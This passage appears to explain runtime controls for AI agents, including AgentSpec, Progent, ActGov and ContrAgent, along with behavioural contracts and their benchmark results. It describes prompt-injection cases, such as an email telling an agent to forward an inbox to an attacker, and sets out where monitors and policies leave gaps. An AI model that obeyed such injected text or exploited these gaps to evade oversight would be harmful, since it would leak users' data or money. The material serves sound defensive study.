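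Testing a boundary from the inside is a direct way to find such gaps. For Claude Code, Anthropic suggests asking the agent to try something the sandbox should block, such as creating a file in the user's home folder. The agent has to run the command, because commands the user types usually run outside the sandbox. For a security exercise, the equivalent is trying to reach an outside address from the test environment before the model starts and after each configuration change.

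## Rules on single tool calls

A rule on a single tool call names a tool, states a condition on the call and specifies what happens when the condition holds. Unlike a sandbox, a rule on the email tool can distinguish an email to the supplier from one to a competitor, because the recipient is one of the call's arguments.

### Trigger, check and response

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing these rules. A rule's trigger is the event that activates it, such as a proposed call to a particular tool. Its check is a list of conditions that must all be true for the rule to apply. Its enforce part specifies the response.

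Their main example is an agent with access to a bank account, whose user asks it to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son and regularly receives money, so the transfer should go through without interruption. But the user may also know a new employee called Bob. The rule reads:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". When the agent proposes a transfer, AgentSpec runs `is_to_family_member`, a short function written in ordinary code. If the money is going to the son, the condition is false and the transfer proceeds. If it is going to the employee, the condition is true and the agent pauses until the user approves or rejects the transfer.

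The rule is easy to read because the difficult part is in the function. Somebody has to write that function and keep its list of family accounts up to date. If it compares first names rather than account numbers, it will approve both Bobs.

AgentSpec has four responses:

- `stop` ends the agent's run.
- `user_inspection` asks the user whether to proceed.
- `invoke_action` carries out an action that the rule's author chose in advance.
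- `llm_self_examine` tells the model that it has violated the rule and has it plan a different action.

A change in the agent's surroundings or the end of a task can also trigger a rule. If no rule applies to a call, the call runs.

### AgentSpec in code, homes and cars

Wang and colleagues tested hand-written AgentSpec rules on three kinds of agent. The first writes and runs Python code. They gave it 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as posting sensitive files online, and wrote 25 rules to catch them. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 (79%). They claim that the rules prevented over 90% of unsafe executions, but the figures support this only if we leave out two categories in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the flaw being tested. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless, so about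 one interruption in six was unnecessary.

The second agent controls a household robot. Without rules, it carried out up to 79% of dangerous instructions, depending on the category, and with rules it carried out none. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A single rule covered 96 of the 250 dangerous cases. It stops the robot from pouring a liquid onto anything that isn't on a list of things that may get wet, so the robot can water a houseplant but can't pour water onto a laptop.

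The third agent drives a car. With rules taken from an earlier project, it obeyed traffic law in all eight scenarios where it had previously broken the law or failed to finish its journey. One rule adjusts the car's following and stopping distances when the vehicle ahead is less than ten metres away.

Evaluating the conditions took under three milliseconds on average, while runs of the code and robot agents lasted 10 to 25 seconds. But the people who wrote the rules knew which risks the tests would contain, so the results show that the language can express useful rules, not how many dangers people would have anticipated without that knowledge.

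Wang and colleagues also had o1, an OpenAI model then state of the art, write the rules from examples. For the household robot, they report 95.56% precision and 70.96% recall. As these terms are normally used, this means that nearly all of the rules' interventions were justified, but the rules missed about 29% of the dangerous actions. However, the paper also gives 95.56% as the share of risky cases that the rules caught, which is normally called recall, so it is unclear which kind of error was more common.

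Some rules were too permissive. One about lit candles never checked whether the robot was holding one, and another did not class a kettle full of wine as unsafe to heat. Another rule was too strict, because o1 turned a guideline about pouring liquids safely into a ban on all pouring, including watering houseplants.

In the other two settings, o1's rules caught 87.26% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. Some code rules covered only the protected files named in the examples. One driving rule made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres.

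### Allow and forbid rules in Progent

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that denies by default. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool, under conditions on the arguments such as an exact value, a maximum or a text pattern. The enforcement point evaluates a call in this order:

1. It collects the rules for the tool that the call names.
2. It tries the forbid rules. If one matches the arguments, it blocks the call.
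3. It tries the allow rules. If one matches, the call runs unchanged.
4. If nothing has matched, it blocks the call.

Normally the model then receives the refusal and continues, but a rule can instead end the run or ask the user what to do.

Denying by default requires someone to list everything a task needs. Because this list differs from task to task, Progent has a language model write a policy for each request and revise it as the agent gathers more information.

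In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to do what an email from alice@gmail.com, titled "TODOs for the week", asks for. The policy changes as follows:

| Policy | What has just become known | Calls allowed |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | The user's request | Searching for that email by its sender and subject |
| P2 | The email asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack | The search, plus reading emails, looking up the user's Slack details and sending Slack messages |
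| P3 | The user's Slack handle is `alice` | As in P2, but Slack messages may go only to `alice` |
| P4 | A recent email contains an instruction to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com | As in P3 |
| P5 | The agent's attempt to forward the inbox failed | As in P4 |

Under P4, the agent follows the injected instruction and proposes a `send_email` call to Eve. No rule allows that tool, so the enforcement point blocks the call. The agent then posts the summary to `alice` under P5, and the user gets what they asked for.

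The legitimate instructions and the attack both reached the agent through emails, and either could lead the model to ask for more permissions. Something other than the model has to tell a legitimate request from one caused by the attack.

### How the solver sorts policy updates

After each tool call, the model judges whether the result might require a new policy. It makes this judgement from the user's request and the call, without seeing the result, so text planted in the result can't influence it. If the model judges that a new policy might be needed, it reads the result and writes a candidate policy.

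Progent then compares the candidate policy with the current one. The update is a narrowing if the current policy already allows every call that the candidate allows. To check this for all possible arguments, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a call that the candidate would allow and the current policy would block. If there is none, Progent applies the update automatically. Otherwise the update is an expansion and needs approval.

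The step from P2 to P3 is a narrowing because it only limits who can receive Slack messages. The step from P1 to P2 is an expansion because it adds three tools. If the injected email had led the model to add `send_email` to P4, the solver would have classified that as an expansion too.

Some updates remove one permission and add another. For example, an update might remove permission to read emails and add permission to send them. The paper's formal definition and algorithm treat this as an expansion because it allows at least one new call. The paper's overview, however, describes an expansion as a strictly larger set of calls, which would exclude this case. If the approver rejects the update, the old policy stays in force, so the agent keeps permission to read emails.

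### What monotonic confinement guarantees

Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement. Between one approval and the next, the set of allowed calls can shrink or stay the same, but it can't grow. How much protection this gives depends on who approves expansions, and the paper compares four settings:

- No updates. The first policy applies for the whole task, so the agent can't gain permissions.
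- Automatic denial. Progent applies narrowings and rejects every expansion. The agent never gets more than the first policy allowed, though the Slack task above would stall after the first step unless a separate rule allowed the missing tools.
- Manual approval. A person reviews the first policy and every expansion. The set grows only when that person agrees, which includes the times they agree by mistake.
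- Automatic approval. Progent accepts every expansion. The guarantee still holds on paper because each expansion has an approval, but it no longer limits anything. An attacker who can influence the policy-writing model can obtain new permissions.

The guarantee also doesn't establish that the first policy was right. Except under manual approval, Progent accepts that policy as the model wrote it.

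Organisations can add fixed policies, which take priority over the model's. If a fixed policy forbids a call, the call stays blocked under all four settings, including automatic approval. Fixed permissions also take priority, so the model can't later narrow them for a particular task.

In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), Villa, Kohno and colleagues warn that hostile text in a tool's result could lead the model to loosen the policy. Their description of Progent omits the solver check, which would flag such a change, but their warning still applies wherever approval is automatic.

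### Progent's results

Progent's main tests used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as both the agent and the policy writer. On AgentDojo, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%. According to *NOMOS*, which quotes the second version of Progent's paper, the agent completed 76.3% of its tasks with Progent and 79.4% without it. On ASB, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and utility stayed about the same.

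Shi and colleagues obtained these figures with automatic approval, to simulate a careless user who accepts everything. This makes the test harder for Progent, but it also means that the low attack rates came from policies that the model mostly wrote well, not from monotonic confinement.

The researchers also left out two hotel-recommendation attacks from AgentDojo, which need no forbidden tool call.

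The other settings gave similar or better protection on AgentDojo. The first policy alone reduced attack success to 2.5%. Automatic denial did slightly better than automatic approval. No attack succeeded with manual approval, but the researchers assumed a highly security-aware reviewer who would never let the agent send money to unrestricted recipients.

Only 6% of policy updates were expansions that needed approval, so a reviewer wouldn't be asked often. But this is a share of updates, not tasks, and one mistaken approval can let an attack succeed. Many AgentDojo requests also state their goal clearly, so the first policy can cover most of what the agent needs. Requests that depend on what the agent finds while working would probably lead to more expansions.

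Most of the remaining attacks on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Hand-written rules reduced the rate on ASB to zero.

Progent also helped with agents that were harder to fool. With Claude Sonnet 4, it cut attack success from 6.8% to 0.5%. Shi and colleagues then attacked the model that writes Progent's policies, for example by adding a reminder to permit the tools the attack required. Attack success rose only marginally. These were the developers' own attacks, and Narisetty and colleagues have since tried others.

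### When the request doesn't contain the answer

A policy based on the user's request can fail when the request omits a detail the policy needs to check. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved in a file. The account number appears only in the file, so a policy based on the request can't specify the right account. According to *NOMOS*, an attacker's account number can then pass the check. A stricter rule that allows payments only to accounts the user named or has paid before blocks the attacker's payment, but also the real one. A better rule would have to check where the account number came from.

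A low attack success rate may not reveal this kind of looseness, because an agent that ignores an injected instruction never tests the policy with the harmful call. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents such calls to the control directly. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to raise a standing rent payment to the amount in a landlord's notice. The notice also contains an injected instruction to redirect the user's Spotify payment to the attacker. A rule that checks only the tool's name would permit both changes.

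Sharma and colleagues tested five controls, including Progent and Claude Code's auto mode. They measured the share of necessary calls each control let through and how many unnecessary calls it would allow. They weighted unnecessary calls by harm, with a file read counting as 1 and an irreversible payment as 27. Two controls scored almost the same on unnecessary calls, but agents completed 37 percentage points more of the ordinary tasks under one than under the other. A tight policy therefore doesn't have to mean fewer completed tasks than a loose one.

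### Fixed rules with a model supplying the facts

Progent's model writes rules while the agent works. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) limits the model at that stage to answering fixed questions about each call. Rules that people reviewed and froze before deployment then determine whether the call runs.

Suppose an agent paying a bill proposes a transfer. Ordinary code can establish that the task permits transfers and that the call sends money out. It can't always tell what an account number in a long document is for, so a model labels the number's role, such as "payment payee", and its origin. The model must choose the origin from six values, including a target the user named explicitly, untrusted injected content and "unknown". If it chooses injected content, a fixed rule blocks the transfer.

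A model drafts the rules before deployment, using descriptions of the tools, ordinary tasks and recorded attacks. A solver then searches for any combination of facts that would satisfy the rules but violate a stated safety requirement. If it finds one, the rules go back for revision. Administrators review the final rules before they go into use.

There are still two main ways for errors to enter:

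- Wrong labels. If the model labels the attacker's account as one the user named, the rules can allow the transfer. An attacker can't make the model answer outside the six values, but may be able to make it choose the wrong one.
- Missing requirements. The solver checks only the safety requirements that somebody wrote down, using only the facts that ActGov records. It can't find a danger that neither of them describes.

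Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov with four agent models. With ActGov, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo, and at most 0.7% succeeded on AgentDyn. Only 3.1% to 11.1% of attacks succeeded against the undefended agents, so there was limited room for improvement. The effect on utility varied. On AgentDyn, an agent using Qwen3.6-flash completed 66.7% of its tasks with or without ActGov, but one using DeepSeek-v4-pro fell from 76.7% to 60.0%. Agents using Progent completed far fewer tasks on AgentDyn, although ActGov had an advantage because its rules had been refined on other attack cases from the same benchmark.

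That advantage disappeared when the tools and tasks changed. With rules developed on AgentDojo, the DeepSeek agent completed only 10.0% of AgentDyn's tasks. No attacks succeeded, because the rules blocked nearly everything unfamiliar. An organisation that gives its agent new tools would therefore have to develop and review its rules again.

### Checking rules that a model wrote

Models can save much of the work of writing rules, but the rules they write can run without errors and still be wrong. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) examines policies that a model wrote directly from written requirements. Of the policies that should have limited access by ownership, 60% lacked the necessary condition, as did 44% of those that should have limited it by status. In one typical error, a policy meant for "the assigned nurse" gave access to every nurse.

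*NOMOS* describes errors that made rules unusable. In one case, the requirement was to log users in before doing anything else, and a model wrote a rule that blocked every tool until login, including the two tools that performed the login. Automatic checks can compare candidate rules with the tools' descriptions without using a language model and find, for example, a rule that refers to an argument its tool doesn't have. These checks repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline agent and 13% for a retail agent.

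A second check applies the rules to records of tasks that the agent completed successfully. During development, it found a rule that would have refused 95.9% of one tool's calls in those tasks.

Both checks are better at finding rules that block too much than rules that allow too much. In *NOMOS*'s own tests, one attack succeeded because a rule was weaker than the written policy it was based on. Rules that block too much can also weaken security. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) warns that overly narrow policies lead developers to disable the protection entirely.

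### The limits of foresight

Enforcing a policy perfectly does not fix gaps in the policy itself. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that the strong guarantees of recent systems hold only if the policy they are given is correct, and treats reliably generating correct policies as an open problem. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which presents another rule-based control, cautions that its rules don't prove that the policy is complete. It recommends that people who did not write the rules write the test scenarios, since they may think of different dangers.

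The bank-transfer rule has such a gap, even if its list of family accounts is perfect. It checks who receives the money but not how much, so if the agent misreads $100 as $10,000, the transfer to the son still goes through. Adding a maximum amount would fix that, but the rule would still consider each transfer separately, so it would allow a hundred transfers of $100.

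## Rules on sequences of actions

A policy that checks one call at a time can also let an agent leak a secret. Suppose a company lets its agent read confidential files so it can write internal reports, and also lets it email outside addresses so it can answer suppliers. If the agent reads a merger plan and emails a summary to a supplier, it discloses the plan even though each step is within its permissions.

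A rule that checks only the last call can't stop an agent from emailing confidential information without also blocking harmless messages. Two runs might end with the same email, "The figure is 4.2 million." In one run the agent took the figure from published accounts, and in the other from unreleased ones. The two calls are identical, so the rule must either allow both or block both. The company could withdraw the agent's permission to read unreleased accounts or to send email, but the agent could then do only half its job.

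Developers can write code that records earlier calls for a rule to check. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) accepts that such code can check a finite history, but argues for a reusable rule language instead of new code for each application.

### Policies on the whole path

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, define a policy as a function of everything that has happened so far:

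```
π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]
```

- `A` is the agent's identity, with registered details such as its purpose and owner.
- `P` is the path, meaning the steps the agent has completed, with their inputs and outputs.
- `s*` is the step the agent proposes, whose result nobody knows yet.
- `Σ` holds facts shared across the organisation's agents, such as which of them have read which kinds of data.

The function returns the probability that the proposed step would violate the policy. The same inputs always give the same number, so an auditor can reproduce a decision. An ordinary list of permitted tools is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of step.

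Their policy against leaks assigns each data source a sensitivity level. A step that sends data outside gets a score equal to the highest level the agent has read divided by the top of the scale, and any other step scores 0. If the merger plan is at level 3 on a scale that ends at 4, an outside email scores 0.75 after the agent has read the plan. The enforcement point needs to store only the highest level so far, not the whole path. But the score doesn't depend on what the email contains, so a lunch invitation would also score 0.75.

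Another of their policies stops a high-risk agent from acting externally unless the path contains a human approval. The policy as written counts any earlier approval, so once a manager has approved one email, the agent can send the next without a new approval.

### From a step to a risk budget

Kaptein and colleagues combine the policies' results into one score for each step, which is the probability that the step violates at least one policy. If two policies return 0.3 and 0.2, the score is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.44. The enforcement point compares the score with thresholds that the organisation sets, then lets the step run, pauses it for a hint or an approval, or blocks it and ends the task.

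The organisation aims to get as much value as possible from its agents' tasks while keeping the expected sum of the tasks' final scores within a risk budget, B. With a budget of 0.1, the organisation tolerates an average of 0.1 policy-violating tasks at any moment.

The paper reports no experiments, and the budget is less convincing than the policies for single steps. The authors' company, Kyvvu, sells a system based on the framework, but that system treats the scores as severity ratings because Kyvvu lacks the data to turn them into real probabilities. The formula also assumes that policies fail independently. Ten policies that each return 0.1 produce a score of 0.65, even if the same fact triggers all of them. A task's final score is the score of its last step. If an agent emails the merger plan and then saves a file, the leak policy contributes nothing to the final score, because saving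 a file sends nothing outside.

### Temporal rules in ContrAgent

Many rules on paths concern the order of events, and temporal logic is a notation for stating such rules. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses it in a system called ContrAgent. Its formulas apply to the trace, the ordered record of the agent's actions. They combine simple tests, such as whether the agent is calling the refund tool or whether an amount is at most $42. Ordinary code evaluates these tests at each action. Four operators connect the tests over time: G (always), F (eventually), X (at the next action) and U (until).

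Each contract in ContrAgent has two formulas. The assumption states what the agent's surroundings must provide, such as valid authorisation data from a policy service. The guarantee states what the agent must do in return, such as keeping refunds within the authorised limit. While the session is still running, the contract has one of three verdicts:

- IDLE: the assumption has failed and no later event can repair it, so the guarantee no longer applies.
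- FAIL: the agent has broken the guarantee beyond repair, and the assumption has not permanently failed.
- ACTIVE: neither of these has happened, though the agent may still owe an action.

Even when the verdict is IDLE, the monitor rejects any event that would permanently break either formula. An operator can tell from the verdict whether to look for the fault in the agent or in its surroundings.

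### A refund rule, call by call

The rule "no refund before the agent has verified the customer's identity" looks like this, where ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or":

```
(¬refund U verify) ∨ G ¬refund
```

The first half says that no refund happens until a verification does. Because "until" requires the verification to happen eventually, the second half is needed for sessions that contain neither. The rule has no assumption that could fail, so its verdict is never IDLE. Here is how it applies to four proposed calls:

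| Proposed call | Trace before the call | Verdict with the call added | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| `look_up_order` | Empty | ACTIVE | The call runs |
| `issue_refund` | Order lookup | FAIL | The monitor blocks the call and removes it from the trace |
| `verify_identity` | Order lookup | ACTIVE | The call runs |
| `issue_refund` | Order lookup, verification | ACTIVE | The call runs |

The second and fourth calls can have the same arguments. After blocking the second, the monitor sends the model a message with the rule the call broke and the action required first.

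In this version of the rule, the test `verify` is true once the agent calls the verification tool, even if the customer then gives the wrong date of birth. A better rule would test the tool's result and also compare the account numbers so that verifying one customer doesn't allow a refund to another. ContrAgent has tests for both.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) applies similar ordering rules while the model is still writing the call, for example to stop an agent from opening sensitive data before authenticating the user. According to Xiao and colleagues, this method relies on controlling the model's output token by token. A company that uses another firm's hosted model may not have that control.

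### How ContrAgent performed

The main live test used SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in seven settings, such as a bank and a library. Each setting has a written procedure that permits some requests and forbids others. The test ran 40 tasks per setting, using an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025.

| Control | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked | Median extra time per task |
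|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judging each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The prompt worked worst with long procedures. When a task had ten or more conditions, the prompted agent completed only 18% of the tasks it was allowed to do. With a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks. ContrAgent still blocked 98%, but its share of completed tasks fell to 68%.

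Xiao and colleagues compiled the contracts from the same procedures the benchmark uses for scoring, so the test mainly shows that ContrAgent can enforce a policy somebody has already written down precisely. They also applied the contracts to recordings of 23 models. The contracts caught about 75% of 5,435 unsafe runs, and the researchers attribute the rest to gaps in what the contracts cover.

The AgentDojo test also used recordings. The rule blocked a call with side effects if its target came from a tool's output, hadn't been named by the user and wasn't among the task's legitimate targets. Across 22 models, attack success fell from 18.0% to 5.3%. However, the researchers took the legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's record of what each task should change, which a real deployment wouldn't have. A version with rules learned from the attacks reduced attack success to 1.7%, but it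 was tested on those same attacks.

ContrAgent can also grade finished runs. On R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records, it found 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of those it flagged were unsafe. On τ²-bench, another customer-service benchmark, Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of tasks on all four attempts, depending on the setting, but in every one of those tasks it broke a rule on at least one attempt. Most of this gap was due to a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Excluding that rule raised the share of tasks completed four times without a violation from zero to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three settings.

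Two of the paper's three authors are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent grew out of.

### What a monitor can and can't enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider identified which policies a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and halt the program before a violation. Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. Every violation of a safety property occurs at a definite step and can't be undone by later steps, so the monitor has to halt the program before that step.

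One of his examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor has two states, "no file read" and "file read". When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to the second state, where it halts the program at any attempt to send a message. The monitor needs to store only its current state, however long the program runs.

The monitor can't make a required event happen. Schneider gives the example of a customer who pays for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else after the payment, but the seller can still do nothing. The violation never becomes final, because the seller could always provide the service later. ContrAgent has the same problem with a rule that the agent must send a confirmation after each refund. The verdict stays ACTIVE however long the agent delays, and becomes FAIL only if the session ends without the confirmation.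 ContrAgent can remind the agent before the session ends, but only after the refund has gone out.

Designers can partly enforce a duty by turning it into a prohibition. *MENTOR* (2026) treats the end of the task as a call named `done` and blocks it while required steps remain. ContrAgent can require a particular tool as the next action and reject everything else. In both cases the agent could still crash or keep proposing calls that the monitor rejects. A control that can take actions itself is more powerful. For example, a rule using AgentSpec's `invoke_action` could send the confirmation.

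Schneider shows that a monitor can enforce a limit on waiting measured in program steps, but not one measured in seconds, because time keeps passing after the monitor halts the program.

He also shows why it is hard to block exactly those emails that leak the merger plan. Whether information flowed from the plan into an email depends partly on what the email would have said if the plan had been different, and a monitor observes only the run that took place. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as "no outside email after reading the plan", but this also blocks harmless messages. As with any reference monitor, the rule must also cover every route out, including uploads and calendar invitations.

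### Harmful combinations of permitted calls

*ToolGuardian* uses a stricter rule of this kind. In its worked example, an agent reads customer records with a database tool and then updates a project on GitHub. Both tools pass the system's checks before use, and the task permits both calls. The enforcement point still denies the workflow, because a sensitive read comes before an external update and nobody has declared an exception. It doesn't check whether the update contains any of the records.

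The paper tests 20 scenarios, 12 with a single call and eight with a workflow of several steps. It implements the policy as logical rules, as ordinary code and as instructions to a language model, and all three versions judged every scenario correctly. Without the rules about combinations, the ordinary code still judged all 12 single calls correctly but only four of the eight workflows. All four mistakes let a forbidden workflow through. The language model, given the same facts without the explicit rules, judged 15 of the 20 scenarios correctly.

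The paper cautions that the catalogue is "small and co-designed with the policy rules", so the perfect scores show that the three versions worked as intended on these cases. The drop from eight workflows to four is more informative because it shows that the combination rules caught dangers that checks on single calls missed.

Benchmarks are just starting to directly test harm that arises only when an agent combines plausible actions. *AgentHazard* (2026) notes that earlier benchmarks don't do this, and introduces tasks designed for the purpose.

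### Memory across agents and sessions

Enforcing a rule on sequences requires a record of earlier actions. The agent's own memory is a poor place for that record because an attacker may be able to influence it. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) keeps the record in the enforcement layer and doesn't base its fixed rules on an agent's unsupported claims about where a value came from. If one agent reads a sensitive value and another tries to send it, the enforcement layer can match the attempt to the earlier read.

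Without a shared record, two agents can together break a rule that neither breaks alone. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank that must keep its advisers' knowledge of pending deals away from its traders. An advisory agent that has read deal data delegates a task to a trading agent, and the reply may bring trading information back to the advisory agent. Each agent's path looks acceptable on its own, so the policy has to use the shared facts in `Σ`. Kaptein and colleagues suggest that a delegated task should return, along with its result, at least the highest sensitivity level and any barriers touched.

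Two agents acting at the same moment might each check that an order has not been refunded, and then both refund it. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) calls this stale authorization, because the facts behind a decision changed before the action ran. It proposes a trusted component that supplies the facts and records each change together with the action that causes it. Kyvvu's system allows its shared record to lag slightly behind events, and Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that the system may miss violations when many agents run at once.

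Work can also continue in a later session. ContrAgent's record covers one session, so an agent could save a summary of the merger plan on Monday and email it on Tuesday, when the new record wouldn't show that it had read the plan. Starting afresh each session is sensible for permissions. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, a policy can require approval from the current session, so yesterday's approval doesn't authorise today's call. But the plan is still secret on Tuesday, so it is dangerous to drop the prohibition on sharing it. A permanent prohibition on the agent would also cause problems, because an agent that had once read the plan could never email a supplier again. Attaching the restriction to the saved summary, as a label that remains readable in later sessions, would avoid both problems.

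## Contracts: preconditions, invariants and budgets

Each rule described so far guards against one danger, such as a refund without an identity check. A contract gathers the conditions for a whole task into one document. ContrAgent's contracts mainly concern the order of events, while other contracts add conditions on data, results and resources. Some clauses can stop an action, but others are only checked after it has run, so a contract can look strict and still prevent very little.

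### Design by contract

In 1992 the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer described design by contract, a method for stating what each part of a program owes to the parts that use it. For a routine that withdraws money from an account, the clauses might be:

- Precondition: before the routine runs, the amount is positive and no larger than the balance.
- Postcondition: after it runs, the balance has fallen by exactly that amount.
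- Invariant: the balance is never negative, whichever routine has just run.

The precondition is preventive because the program can refuse to run the routine. The postcondition is checked after the withdrawal, so it cannot stop a wrong one, although the program can sometimes cancel it before anybody relies on it. Checking the invariant prevents an overdraft if the software calculates the new balance before allowing the withdrawal, but only detects one if the software inspects the account afterwards.

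In ordinary software, if the precondition held and the postcondition failed, the fault is in the routine and a programmer can usually fix it. But an agent may handle the same request correctly one time and wrongly the next, with no faulty line of code to repair.

An agent's task can have several acceptable results, so in Song's method for company agents, the contract describes a class of acceptable outcomes rather than one particular answer or sequence of tool calls. These outcomes can include declining to answer or passing the case to a person. The contract also states the preconditions (the caller's authority, the state of the session and the evidence the agent needs), the request that starts the work, the limits, and a procedure for grading the run. The preconditions can stop work from starting, while grading happens after the run. The limits can be kept in a separate file with its own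 version number, so a company can lower a spending cap that several contracts share without rewriting each of them.

### The parts of a behavioural contract

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, separates hard constraints, which must never fail, from soft ones, which may fail briefly if the agent recovers.

| Part | What it covers | Example | When it can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | The state before the agent starts | The applicant's credit score is available | Before the session |
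| Hard invariants | The state at every step | No personal data in the output | After a step, unless software checks the output before releasing it |
| Soft invariants | The state at every step | A professional tone | As for hard invariants, followed by recovery |
| Hard governance rules | Every action | A spending limit or a banned tool | Before the action |
| Soft governance rules | Every action | A warning about the token budget | Before the action, followed by recovery |
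| Recovery | Broken soft constraints | Asking the model to rewrite its answer | After a failure |

The last column shows what a deployer could arrange. At each step, the monitor in Bhardwaj's own software, AgentAssert, evaluates the constraints, updates the scores, sends alerts, attempts to recover from soft violations and resets its recovery counters. These functions do not include blocking a call that breaks a hard rule, so a company that wants its spending limit to prevent payments would have to connect that clause to an enforcement point.

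### Whether recovery may loosen a limit

An agent that keeps proposing refunds above its $75 cap could return to compliance by proposing smaller refunds, or the control could raise the cap to $100. Either change would reduce the number of violations.

In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) rule out raising a limit. The automatic controller can only keep the limit, tighten it or stop the agent. Each stage of a control may restrict earlier decisions but never relax them, because an attacker could otherwise cause the system to loosen its own thresholds. Progent's monotonic confinement is similar, although it lets permissions expand with approval.

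This position makes practical sense because staff can pay a wrongly blocked refund an hour later, but they may not be able to recover the money from one that was wrongly allowed.

However, Bhardwaj defines recovery as a function that takes a broken soft constraint and the current state and returns a short sequence of corrective actions, not as loosening a threshold. Recovery doesn't apply to hard constraints. Where no corrective action exists, the monitor refers the case to a person or a supervising program. The options range from changing the prompt to reducing the agent's autonomy to ending the session. The contract tolerates some soft violations, but whoever writes the contract sets that tolerance before the session starts. The objection therefore applies to controls that relax their own limits, not to recovery as Bhardwaj defines it.

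Only ever tightening limits also has a drawback, because a limit tightened after a false alarm stays tight until somebody outside the system resets it. Marín and Chaudhary prove that their controller always has a permitted move, but stopping the agent counts as one, so the proof doesn't show that the agent can keep working. They leave quantitative tests to later work.

### What probabilistic compliance promises

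Bhardwaj's definition of compliance allows for the model's unpredictability with three numbers, p, δ and k. Provided that the preconditions held at the start, an agent complies with its contract over a session if both of these statements are true:

- With probability at least p, no hard constraint fails at any step.
- With probability at least p, whenever the share of satisfied soft constraints falls below 1 − δ, it is back to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

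Under a contract with ten soft constraints, p = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and k = 3, the agent may break one soft constraint at any time. If it breaks two, it has three steps to repair at least one. If a company runs 1,000 sessions a day, about ten could have a hard violation and the agent would still comply with the contract.

The number p therefore describes an agent's reliability and doesn't stop any action. An enforcement point that compares every refund with the cap would enforce the cap in all 1,000 sessions. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) also aims for a guarantee that holds for every agent, by checking proofs sent with the agent's requests.

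Bhardwaj shows how much recovery can improve compliance figures. If an agent complies at each step with probability 0.99 and the steps are independent, it has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a violation. If recovery repairs 95% of violations, the chance that none remains unrepaired is at least 1 − (100 × 0.01 × 0.05) = 95%. But the 95%, unlike the 37%, includes sessions in which the agent committed violations and then corrected them. Correction is a real improvement for tone, because the agent can write a more polite answer, but it helps much less when a transfer has already reached the wrong account.

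### The drift bound and its assumptions

Bhardwaj uses "drift" for a gradual departure from the contract over a long session. For example, a customer-support agent might start out accurate and later invent product features. The drift score runs from 0 to 1. It combines the weighted share of broken constraints with a measure of how far the agent's recent mix of actions differs from a reference recorded during compliant behaviour. For the mathematics, Bhardwaj uses only the measure of actions and assumes that it changes like this:

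```
dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW
```

Here α is the speed at which the agent drifts without correction, γ is the strength of the correction and the last term is random noise. The correction, γD, grows with the drift D and offsets α when D = α/γ, which is the long-run average drift. With α = 0.02 and γ = 0.1, the average is 0.2. A stronger correction also reduces the variance around the average, which is σ²/(2γ).

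The result follows from the equation, but Bhardwaj assumes the equation rather than deriving it from how language models behave. The equation requires constant rates, normally distributed noise and a correction that stays proportional to the drift. A prompt injection that suddenly changes an agent's behaviour violates these assumptions. The paper's condition that γ must exceed α guarantees only that the average drift is below 1, and the score can't exceed 1 anyway. An agent with a low average drift can also still make a single disastrous payment.

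Contracts for agents that work in a chain need the further assumption that the agents fail independently. Under this assumption, Bhardwaj calculates that if five agents each comply with probability 0.95, and the four handoffs between them each succeed with probability 0.98, the chain complies with probability of at least 0.71. But agents built on the same model may fail on the same inputs. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) takes up this problem and measures how several contracted agents behave together.

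### Testing behavioural contracts

The first test of AgentAssert used 200 invented records of agent sessions, each five to eight steps long. AgentAssert found every violation marked in the records. The test involved no language model, so it shows only that the software applies its contract language correctly.

The live experiments covered 1,980 sessions with seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Compliance with hard constraints ranged from 88% to 100%. Recovery always succeeded with the frontier models, but its success rate was as low as 17% with the others. Average drift stayed below 0.27.

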